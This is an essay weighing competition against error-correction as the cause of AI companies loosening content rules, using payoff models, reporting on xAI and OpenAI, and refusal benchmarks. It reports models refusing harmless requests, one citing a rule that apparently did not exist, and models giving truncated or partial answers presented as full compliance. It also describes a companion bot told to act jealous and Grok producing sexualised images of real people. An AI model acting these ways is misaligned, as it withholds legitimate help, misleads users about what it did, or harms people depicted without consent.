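Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 50 million users and strict rules. All figures here are invented. If one company loosens its rules alone, it gains 10 million users from the other. Loosening also brings lawsuits, bad press and lost business customers, which together hurt a company as much as losing 4 million users. Each cell below gives Alder's result and then Birch's, in millions of users, with 4 million subtracted for any company that loosened.

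| Invented payoffs (Alder, Birch) | Birch stays strict | Birch loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays strict | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| Alder loosens | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

If Birch stays strict, Alder gets 56 by loosening and 50 by staying strict. If Birch loosens, Alder gets 46 by loosening and 40 by staying strict. Alder therefore loosens no matter what it expects Birch to do, and Birch reasons the same way. Both end up at 46, which is the 50 million users they started with minus the cost of loosening, and either would drop to 40 by going back alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models in such situations, includes a scenario in which two AI companies choose between enforcing their safeguards against abuse and quietly loosening them. The company that loosens alone does best, partly because its rival's strictness still blocks many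 bad actors.

The result depends on two quantities: the number of users a company gains by loosening alone (*g*) and the cost it bears for loosening (*c*). Loosening pays whenever *g* is greater than *c*, and the two companies end up worse off together whenever *c* is greater than zero. The trap therefore exists when

0 < *c* < *g*

In the example, *c* is 4 and *g* is 10. But if a company removes only needless refusals, *c* may be negative, because its users are happier and nobody sues. With *c* at −3, both companies would loosen their rules and finish at 53. Competition would then have corrected over-refusal, so a company that loosened its rules to win users hasn't necessarily lowered its standards in any harmful sense.

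The table also covers only the companies. Suppose each company that loosens does harm worth 15 to people who aren't its customers, such as women whose photographs its users edit. If both loosen, outsiders lose 30, while the companies lose only 8 between them. Courts could change the companies' decision by making them pay for the harm. A company that had to cover 40% of it would face a total cost of 4 + 6 = 10 and gain nothing by loosening.

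### When the argument holds

If no users switch products to get fewer restrictions, *g* is zero and there is no race. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets has little reason to leave because it won't write erotica, and a school or a bank may prefer the stricter product. Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses, has kept its ban on all sexually explicit content. The argument is therefore most plausible for consumer products, especially companions and image generators.

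The harm must also fall on people whose reactions don't affect the company's income. The clearest example is an outsider, such as the person in an edited photograph, who has no subscription to cancel. Users who are harmed can leave, and the company then loses some income. But a user who grows dependent on an AI companion may spend more time with it, in which case the harm increases usage.

The argument also requires liability to be weak, and that seems to have changed. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that by May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, had set aside over $500 million for potential litigation losses. Grok and X subscriptions together brought in about $365 million in 2025, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*. Even if only part of the reserve concerns Grok's images, the cost of loosening is no longer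 small. It may well have looked small in August 2025, when xAI launched its "spicy" mode and nobody had yet sued over it.

Finally, a race is more likely when companies can't observe each other's rules, because rivals then take longer to retaliate. In the example, a company that loosens alone gains 6 a month until its rival matches it, and from then on it is 4 a month worse off than if both had stayed strict. If the rival matches after one month, the first company is worse off overall by the end of the third. If the rival takes six months, the first company gains 36 and takes another nine months to lose it. Fudenberg and Koh found something similar for the speed of AI development in a 2026 model of two firms. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

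Content rules fit this last condition least well. Anyone can test whether a chatbot writes erotica, and a company that wants to attract users with a permissive mode has to advertise it. Classifier thresholds and training methods are harder to see. But visibility deters only a company that cares about the later months. One that is far behind and losing money may take the short-term gain, and one that dislikes restrictions on principle may loosen without calculating the payoff. Rivals of either company are then in the second column of the table, where loosening is the better reply.

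### Earlier races, downward and upward

Legal scholars had a similar debate in the 1970s about competition between American states, which earn fees from the companies that incorporate in them. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had won most of this business by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other states had lowered their own standards to compete. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can exploit shareholders, so states have reason to offer better law.

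Standards for car emissions rose after California set tighter limits than the rest of the United States. Carmakers met them rather than lose such a large market, and other states later adopted California's rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995).

The people in edited photographs buy nothing from the company, so they can't protect themselves as buyers, the way Winter's investors could. A California effect is more plausible, since app stores, business customers and large jurisdictions can all insist on stricter rules. But a company can vary software by country much more cheaply than a carmaker can redesign an engine. When X announced limits on revealing images of real people in January 2026, it promised them only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*,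 a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity *e* towards the others, from 0 if it doesn't mind a rival's success to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

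A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *s* can't exceed 1. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Information makes matters worse. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This doesn't contradict the point about observable rules. Knowing that a rival is close encourages haste, while knowing that it has kept its rules makes it safer to keep one's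 own.

The model fits content rules only loosely. Chatbot makers compete for shares of a market with no end point, so they have less reason to give up all caution. On the other hand, a reckless winner in the model loses its prize if it causes a disaster, whereas a chatbot maker may never suffer any loss for harming a stranger. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until none has reason to go further. Critics of the looser rules see the same pattern of small steps in the companies' policies.

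### Predictions that separate the two readings

If competition lowered standards, the record should differ in four ways from one produced by companies correcting their mistakes.

| Prediction | Under competition, the record would show | Under correction, it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Laggards loosen first | Companies with fewer users relaxing a rule before the market leader does | Companies with better models or better evidence of over-refusal moving first |
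| Leaders follow within months | The leader relaxing the same rule soon afterwards, with the rival in mind | Changes that follow new tests or new safety methods, whatever rivals do |
| Loosening covers harmful content too | Unsafe answers rising as refusals fall | Fewer refusals of harmless requests, with no rise in unsafe answers |
| Harm does not reverse it | Companies keeping a change until courts, regulators or business partners force them to drop it | Companies tightening again on their own evidence |

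Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something close to the first two predictions on people. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to test language models, notes that the unsafe choice pays more in each round whatever the other player does. The immediate payoffs therefore resemble those of Alder and Birch.

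The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. An unplanned analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The first effect was robust, but the second was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.113). The experiment therefore more strongly supports the idea that companies copy a rival's loosening than the idea that companies that are behind loosen first, though its 338 participants were playing a game rather than running companies.

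For products, the order of events on sexual content fits the race account. xAI, a laggard, released its "spicy" mode in August 2025, and OpenAI, the market leader, announced adult mode two months later. But OpenAI had changed its written policy before either event, relaxing its rule on erotica in February 2025 after considering the change since May 2024.

A company that cares only about users and money will also tighten its rules once harm becomes expensive, so a reversal does not by itself support the correction reading. It does if the company acts before outsiders force it to, as OpenAI did in June 2025 when it withdrew the o4-mini update after its own monitoring found a problem, but not if the company waits for a lawsuit.

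### What executives and former employees said

The most direct evidence of motive concerns xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. In the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing content, including sexual material. It had earlier told people on several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but by that summer that practice had changed. Elon Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure in meetings called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

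Weeks after Musk began regularly visiting xAI's offices, the company released Ani, a flirtatious anime companion. xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to act jealous. It instructed another companion to keep a stalled conversation going with a fun question or a random story. These instructions are strong evidence of a commercial motive, since a company that only wanted to stop refusing adults' requests would not need to make its chatbot possessive. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals.

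Former employees also linked the permissiveness to xAI's market position. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one who described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase" and struggling to stand out. In a December 2026 lawsuit, New Mexico's attorney general similarly alleges that xAI marketed Grok for "spicy" content that other models prohibited, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. If true, his claim is clearer evidence that xAI neglected safety than of why it did so.

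But competition may not have been Musk's only motive. Another former employee said Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If so, he would have loosened Grok even without a rival to catch. That weakens the claim that competition made xAI move first, but other companies could still have felt pressure to follow.

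OpenAI's executives explained their changes in terms of freedom. When Sam Altman announced adult mode in October 2025, he described it as a way to "treat adult users like adults", and he told critics, "We are not the elected moral police of the world". Nolan (2025) reports both remarks in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand from users and might be trying to keep its market share while drawing users from specialised services such as the companion app Replika.

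Becher (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, argued that OpenAI probably made the decision for financial reasons. The company had annual revenue of about $13 billion and had committed to spending $1 trillion over five years. Those figures show that OpenAI needed money, as most companies with large investors do, but not that this need led to the decision.

In an internal memo on 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as competition from Google and others intensified, and said OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, according to Fortune (2025). One aim was for ChatGPT to "answer a wider range of questions", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which gave users fewer "dead ends" and caveats. If Altman meant that ChatGPT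 should refuse less, the memo directly links a loosening to pressure from rivals, but he may have meant only that it should know more.

### Whether permissiveness attracted users

Grok's usage figures suggest that content allowed by permissive policies can make up much of a product's traffic. According to a report by The Information, quoted in Gruber (2026), two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Herald Business, citing the same report, said that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude images, apparently because it was cheaper to use. Other outlets repeated the estimate, but the two employees are its only source. The estimate also covers traffic rather than the number of users, so a small group generating many videos could account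 for much of it.

Grok gained users during the scandal over its images of real people. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January 2026 compared with the same days in December. The app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings to the top ten, and Musk boasted that it was reaching first place in one country after another. Some new users may have come for the images and others out of curiosity about an app in the news, and downloads don't show how many stayed.

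In its *S-1/A*, filed for a stock market listing, SpaceX described "intense competition for user attention" and warned that Grok's downloads and activity could fall when rivals released new models, as had happened in some periods. According to PC Gamer, the company also listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among its risks in the same filing.

People also want companionship from chatbots other than Grok. Nolan cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users, in which companionship and therapy was the most common use. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it, many of them attached to the model as a friend or partner. Changing a chatbot's manner can therefore anger users, but the petitioners wanted a familiar personality, which isn't the same as wanting fewer rules. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to a reported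 650 million in October, after Google released a popular image generator. A company can evidently take users from its rivals by making a better product, without first relaxing its rules on sexual content.

### Why timing is not enough

The order of events can't show whether competition lowered standards. OpenAI announced adult mode two months after Grok's "spicy" mode, in the same month that it reportedly began an earlier internal push called "code orange". But Altman said that new tools for detecting distress and separate rules for minors had made it possible to "safely relax" the restrictions. Several companies could also have loosened their policies at about the same time without copying each other, because their models had improved or their users had the same complaints.

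Supporters of the competitive reading can point to more than dates. Former employees describe a push for usage at xAI, and Ani's instructions show a product designed to hold attention. Anthropic, which depends less on consumers, kept its ban on sexual content, as the theory would predict. The argument is reasonable for xAI but much weaker for OpenAI, where the evidence is mainly outside commentary and one ambiguous phrase in a memo. OpenAI also abandoned adult mode while Grok kept its permissive modes, which would not be expected in a simple race.

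Documents showing what executives expected before they changed a rule would be better evidence. If executives predicted that users would leave for a named rival, and approved the change despite internal warnings of harm, the competitive explanation would be hard to reject. If they had measured needless refusals and checked that unsafe answers would not rise, the same change would look like a correction to an overly strict rule, even if they also hoped to gain users. The lawsuits against xAI may make some of these documents public.

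## Whether the models became more permissive

Both explanations assume that the models loosened along with the documents, and outside tests only partly support that. Models flatly refused fewer requests in 2025 than in 2024, and xAI's began fulfilling almost any request for political writing. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still often declined to write one-sided arguments or attacks on political leaders, and at least one OpenAI model was stricter than the company's older ones. These tests covered only text, so they don't show whether image generators loosened.

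### Writing on contentious subjects

The widest survey is SpeechMap, an open-source project run by the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder. It asks models to write something contentious about nearly 500 themes, including satire, protest and criticism of religion. A second model, the judge, labels each response as complete, evasive or a denial. The compliance score is the percentage of complete responses, so an answer that hedges or meets only part of the request doesn't count. The developer admitted that the results contain noise and that the judge could be biased, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*.

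By April 2025 the project had collected more than 65,000 responses from 34 models. Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of prompts, against an average of 71.3%, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Earlier versions of Grok had hedged on political subjects, so xAI's models had become more permissive. OpenAI had revised its Model Spec in favour of open discussion two months earlier, but its models had not become more permissive, at least on these prompts. xlr8harder had tested 18 OpenAI models from the previous two years, and GPT-4.1 was slightly more willing to comply than its immediate predecessor but notably less willing than earlier models.

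A higher score isn't always better, since xlr8harder concedes that many of the prompts are "intentionally provocative, offensive or immoral". Models agreed to argue for outlawing Judaism in 10.5% of cases, Christianity in 27.4% and Buddhism in 37.1%. A company could reasonably want its model to refuse all three requests, but it would struggle to explain why the rates differ so much. Wording also mattered, as models argued for traditional gender roles 61% of the time and for the same roles with the sexes reversed 92.6% of the time.

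SpeechMap later added an index that ranks AI labs by a six-month moving average of their models' scores, grouped by month of release, with the newest models given the most weight. In the first ranking, xAI came first, Mistral second and Google seventh. OpenAI came 16th and Anthropic 18th of the 19 labs that had released a model in the previous six months. A lab can fall in the ranking just because its rivals become more permissive, so a low position is not evidence that the lab became stricter. A single release can also make a large difference. SpeechMap later reported that xAI lost first place to Mistral after launching Grok 4.20, which scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it didn't.

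An earlier drop in xAI's scores shows how quickly a company can change what its model will write. Grok 4 Fast scored about 78%, although xAI's models typically scored above 90%. After xlr8harder published the result, someone from xAI asked for a retest. The company had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation, to reduce refusals. The reasoning version rose from 77.5% to 94.1% and the non-reasoning version from 77.9% to 97.9%. xAI did not have to change any published rule to achieve this. It evidently cared about its score, as one would expect of a company that markets permissiveness, but a company that regarded the refusals as mistakes might have done the same.

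In 2026 SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, largely because this cut the cost of judging each model from $9.91 to $0.66. It used the new judge to relabel all 569,000 stored responses from 269 models. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive". The changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall share of complete responses fell only from 63.8% to 63.6%. The shares for some models changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini gained 10.6 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%. Anthropic's index score fell from 42.9 to 39.3.

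Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had not changed, so comparing an old score for one Claude model with a new score for the next could make a difference in marking look like a tightening of about six points. Only scores from the same judge can be compared safely, and SpeechMap kept the old labels alongside the new ones to allow this. The averages aren't comparable over time either. The average fell from 71.3% in April 2025 to 63.6%, but the later figure covers about eight times as many models, so the fall doesn't show that models became stricter.

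The new judge comes from xAI, whose own models are in the ranking. The published changes show no obvious favouritism. xAI's score moved by a point or less, and it fell from first place in the same update that changed the judge.

### Fewer refusals, or less visible ones

The most direct evidence of a general loosening comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that tested some of the same companies twice. Its *New Report* (2025), based on more than 500 prompts, found that refusals had declined since 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tested in both years, and the report found that models from all three now engaged more readily with a wider range of views. Most models were still more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post on the same subject, possibly because a user could publish the post unchanged.

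The think tank's ranking looks very different from the SpeechMap index. It put Grok 4 first, GPT-5 second, Claude Sonnet 4 third and Mistral's model sixth. The ranking seems to reflect more than the answers to the prompts. The researchers also reviewed terms of service and transparency reports, and The Future of Free Speech named Mistral among the three companies most willing to engage with challenging subjects, even though its model ranked sixth.

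Refusals can also fall because a model fails to comply in other ways. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, followed several models through the summer of 2025 with a system called AI Watchman. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Of these issues, 401 came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from subjects that China censors heavily. Every two weeks the system gave each model the instruction "repeat after me", followed by a page, and searched the response for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

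Wikipedia's text is neutral in tone and the user had supplied it, so the models had little reason to refuse. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On subjects sensitive in China, it refused about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

The large drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 comes almost entirely from refusals that cited the length of the text. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, even though the researchers had shortened the pages and tried again, while GPT-5 did so in only 5.2%. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues took the overall drop as confirmation of OpenAI's own statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

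That calculation relies on the models' own explanations, which may be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 cited length and complexity when it declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles. Some refusals attributed to length may have been about the subject. The fall from 3.9% to 1.2% is real, but it's unclear how much of it concerns content.

The count also leaves out answers that fail to comply without explicitly refusing. OpenAI's models sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed, or agreed to repeat the whole text and then stopped partway. OpenAI's safe completion method encourages partial help of this kind, which may explain part of the fall in the count. Dai and colleagues consider such answers deceptive when they give an impression of full compliance. When GPT-5 did refuse openly, it cited legal risk far more often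 than the older model had. It declined to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, saying the allegations could be defamatory.

Sometimes a fall in refusals has little to do with policy. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found that GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%) and the later GPT-5.4 refused 2 (0.06%). Two less common languages, Swahili and Zulu, accounted for 14 of GPT-4o's refusals, leaving only two in the other seven languages. The fall probably reflects better handling of Swahili and Zulu rather than a more permissive approach to medicine.

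### Changes that nobody announced

Repeated testing also showed some models suddenly refusing more often in the same months. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation classifier showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI had announced no change to its rules on abortion.

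These percentages come from very few pages. GPT-5's jump was due to two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which it declined to repeat because of medical or procedural details. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so Dai and colleagues ran some of the prompts on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
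| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts at "Abortion", the model did not openly refuse, but it failed to repeat the page. This result is hard to explain by chance. The page on anti-abortion movements, however, had passed in the regular test, and someone who tried it only once would have seen no problem.

The increase coincided with Texas passing a bill that let private individuals sue distributors of abortion pills. The change on Israel came during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and both followed the Trump administration's demand for politically neutral models in federal contracts. Dai and colleagues had too little evidence to tie either change to outside pressure. They also couldn't be certain that OpenAI had changed a policy, since an unrelated update might have had the same effect. GPT-4.1 was stricter about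 abortion that September than in August, but users could not have learned this from OpenAI's documents.

### Criticism of political leaders

By 2026 some models were much more willing to criticise some governments than others. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about political leaders and institutions. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta pays into. The leaders and institutions came from five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

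They sent the prompts in March 2026 from an Australian internet address and repeated each one five times. Classifiers then sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and matched human reviewers 97% of the time in a separate check. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the five freer places and 34% about the five restrictive ones. The averages conceal several kinds of behaviour:

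| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups alike but refused almost a quarter of the requests about each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, its response cited a rule that applied to any political figure "regardless of country". As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such rule existed. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although those laws don't bind a user in Australia.

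The gap appeared only in requests for critical material. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities. Even Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer and limerick, refused 73% of these requests.

The Oversight Board could not determine whether the gap came from company policy, training data or a side effect of safety training. It tested each model only once, so its study can't show whether political criticism had become easier or harder to obtain. It does show that refusals were still common in March 2026, five months after The Future of Free Speech had called them rare. The two findings are compatible, because the think tank asked for arguments and posts about issues, while the Board asked for attacks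 on particular leaders and institutions. The models the Board tested generally refused flyers more often than limericks, and those the think tank tested had been less likely to write posts than arguments. Models seem less likely to comply as a text gets closer to public action.

### Why the results differ

The four projects gave models different tasks and counted different things.

| Study | Task | What counted against a model | Main result |
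|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMap | Write on contentious themes | Anything short of full compliance | OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19 labs |
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat Wikipedia pages | Explicit refusals and error codes | GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, GPT-5 1.2% |
| The Future of Free Speech | Write arguments and posts from a given viewpoint | Refusals, with reversed viewpoints reported separately | Fewer refusals than in 2024 |
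| Oversight Board | Write flyers and limericks against the authorities | Refusals, and neutral or favourable texts | 14% or 34% refused, depending on the place |

A refusal rate of 1.2% on Wikipedia pages doesn't conflict with GPT-5.2's refusal of almost a quarter of the flyers and limericks. Repeating an encyclopedia page is a much easier request to grant than composing propaganda, so similar rates would be surprising. A model that repeats a page on abortion gives the user text they already have, but a case for banning a religion is new material that the user can publish.

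The same update can make a model look more permissive or unchanged, depending on how its responses are scored. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for one-sided articles. It writes 70 of them, answers 20 with a balanced overview and refuses 10. Its maker then retrains it to give an overview in those 10 cases too. Refusals would fall from 10% to zero under AI Watchman's method, while compliance would stay at 70% on SpeechMap's scale. The Oversight Board's method would count 30 refusals both before and after. Users may find an overview more useful than a refusal, but they still don't get the article they requested.

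These differences matter more since companies began training models to give partial answers. The number of outright refusals was a reasonable measure of strictness in 2023, when models mostly either answered or refused. For newer models, the share of requests they fulfil completely is a better measure, although it depends more on the judge. SpeechMap's candidate judges disagreed most about the label "evasive".

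Researchers also usually test a model through an API, the connection that software developers use, and the model can behave differently there than in the consumer app. The company may add its own system prompt to the app, and rewriting Grok 4 Fast's system prompt shifted its compliance by 20 points. AIM Research reported that a moderation filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked nearly 60% of SpeechMap's prompts, regardless of which model was being tested. The Oversight Board switched off the optional filters of the cloud services it used, so its rates describe the underlying models and may be too low for some products.

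Dai and colleagues tried to estimate the combined effect of GPT-5's refusals and OpenAI's moderation classifier in ChatGPT. The classifier alone flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, twice as many as GPT-5 refused. In 81.5% of cases it flagged violence, including in a passage on the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT blocks whatever the classifier flags, as earlier research suggested, its users would see more refusals than a test of GPT-5 alone would find.

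### Stated policy and measured behaviour

OpenAI's documents loosened more clearly than its models did. Seven months after the February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, GPT-5 declined to repeat an encyclopedia's history of abortion, and in March 2026 GPT-5.2 still refused many requests to mock or criticise politicians. Some of those refusals could reflect caution about political campaigning, which OpenAI's usage policy restricts, but GPT-5.2 also refused to write a limerick about the House of Lords, which is hard to count as campaigning.

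Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not treat critics of different governments evenly, though it may well be even-handed in arguments between American parties, which the Oversight Board didn't test. xAI wants to give users as much control as possible, but it twice released a model or mode that refused far more than its others. It acted on the problem in one of these, Grok 4 Fast, after an outsider's test, which may be how it learned of the problem.

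These gaps weaken any argument that infers a policy's effects from its text. A permissive sentence in the Model Spec doesn't prove that ChatGPT became riskier, as critics might claim, or that it stopped refusing legitimate requests, as OpenAI might. The results also don't fit well with a simple race to the bottom. If rivals' permissiveness had forced OpenAI to follow, its models should have moved towards Grok's on political writing, where Grok's lead was largest and easiest to see, but they remained near the bottom of the index. Competition could still have affected sexual content or images, which these studies didn't measure.

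For the models of late 2026, the evidence is clearest on harmless requests. In September 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reported that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, the test on which Llama 2 had done so badly. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, and 59.7% to 98.4% of harmful requests. The models had therefore become far less likely to refuse a harmless request because it contained a word like "kill", while still refusing most harmful ones. But they still over-refused when the wording was trickier, and the figures leave out requests that a company's classifier blocks before the model can answer.

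None of this shows whether the models also became more likely to help with harmful requests. Finding out would require giving each successive model the same harmful and harmless prompts, with its filters in place, and grading partial answers by one standard. SpeechMap comes closest, but it measures how often models write contentious text, much of it lawful.

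## Images of real people: OpenAI's rules and Grok's

OpenAI and xAI both loosened their rules on images in 2025, and both later restricted what users could do with real people's faces. OpenAI's tools upset the families of dead celebrities and angered Hollywood. Grok did far more harm. By outside estimates, it posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images on X, xAI's social network, in about ten days. Both companies' written rules banned pornographic images of real people, but their software blocked very different things.

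### What OpenAI allowed in March 2025

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image generators had filters meant to block any picture of a public figure. When OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o on 25 March 2025, it let users depict adult public figures unless the person opted out. OpenAI expected the change to help with satire, history, education and political speech. It also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, such as a swastika in a lesson on Nazi Germany, and allowed more violence in fiction and art.

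OpenAI kept many restrictions. It aimed to block all erotic images and added safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Users couldn't edit photographs of children, make realistic pictures of public figures under 18, or request images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI also banned extremist propaganda and instructions for making weapons.

Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She mainly argued that companies notice the harm a new tool might do and overlook what people would have made with it. Staff caught themselves asking whether users really needed better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt people. Jang thought this question was flawed, because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. Some old refusals were also insulting. The model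 had declined to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier, which implied that something was wrong with looking that way.

Jang didn't want OpenAI to decide which public figures were "important enough" to protect, so the company opened its opt-out list to anyone its models could depict. This treats famous people equally, but they have to find out about the list and opt out themselves, and by then the pictures may already be circulating. The list does little for private people, who depend on the filters instead, because a model with no training data about someone can depict them only from an uploaded photograph.

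Jang expected some people to accuse OpenAI of "lowering its safety standards", and replied that this didn't do justice to the team's research, debate and care for users. Her reply is about the team's motives. OpenAI's test results say more about the effects. Outside testers tried to make the system break its rules, and OpenAI turned their attempts into an automated test:

| Type of image | Protection in place | Unsafe results | Permitted requests refused |
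|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic | Filters only | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Erotic | Filters and chat model's refusals | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Filters only | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Filters and chat model's refusals | 4.8% | 20.5% |

The filters provided almost all the protection against erotic images, so a less cautious chat model would have made little difference to safety. For violent and hateful images, the chat model's caution prevented nearly half of the unsafe results that would otherwise have got past the filters, but it also led the system to refuse a fifth of the requests it should have granted. OpenAI had loosened its rules on violent and hateful imagery, where the filters were weaker, and kept them strict on sexual imagery, where the filters were stronger. It also conceded that users might find ways to bully someone with a picture that only the victim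 would recognise as abuse, and filters can't be expected to catch such pictures.

OpenAI was most cautious about children. A classifier sorted uploaded photographs into those showing a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither. It recognised 97% of the children in a test set but only 78% of the adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children. Some young-looking adults would therefore be unable to edit their own photographs. OpenAI accepted that inconvenience in order to miss fewer children.

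### Sora 2 and the right to say no

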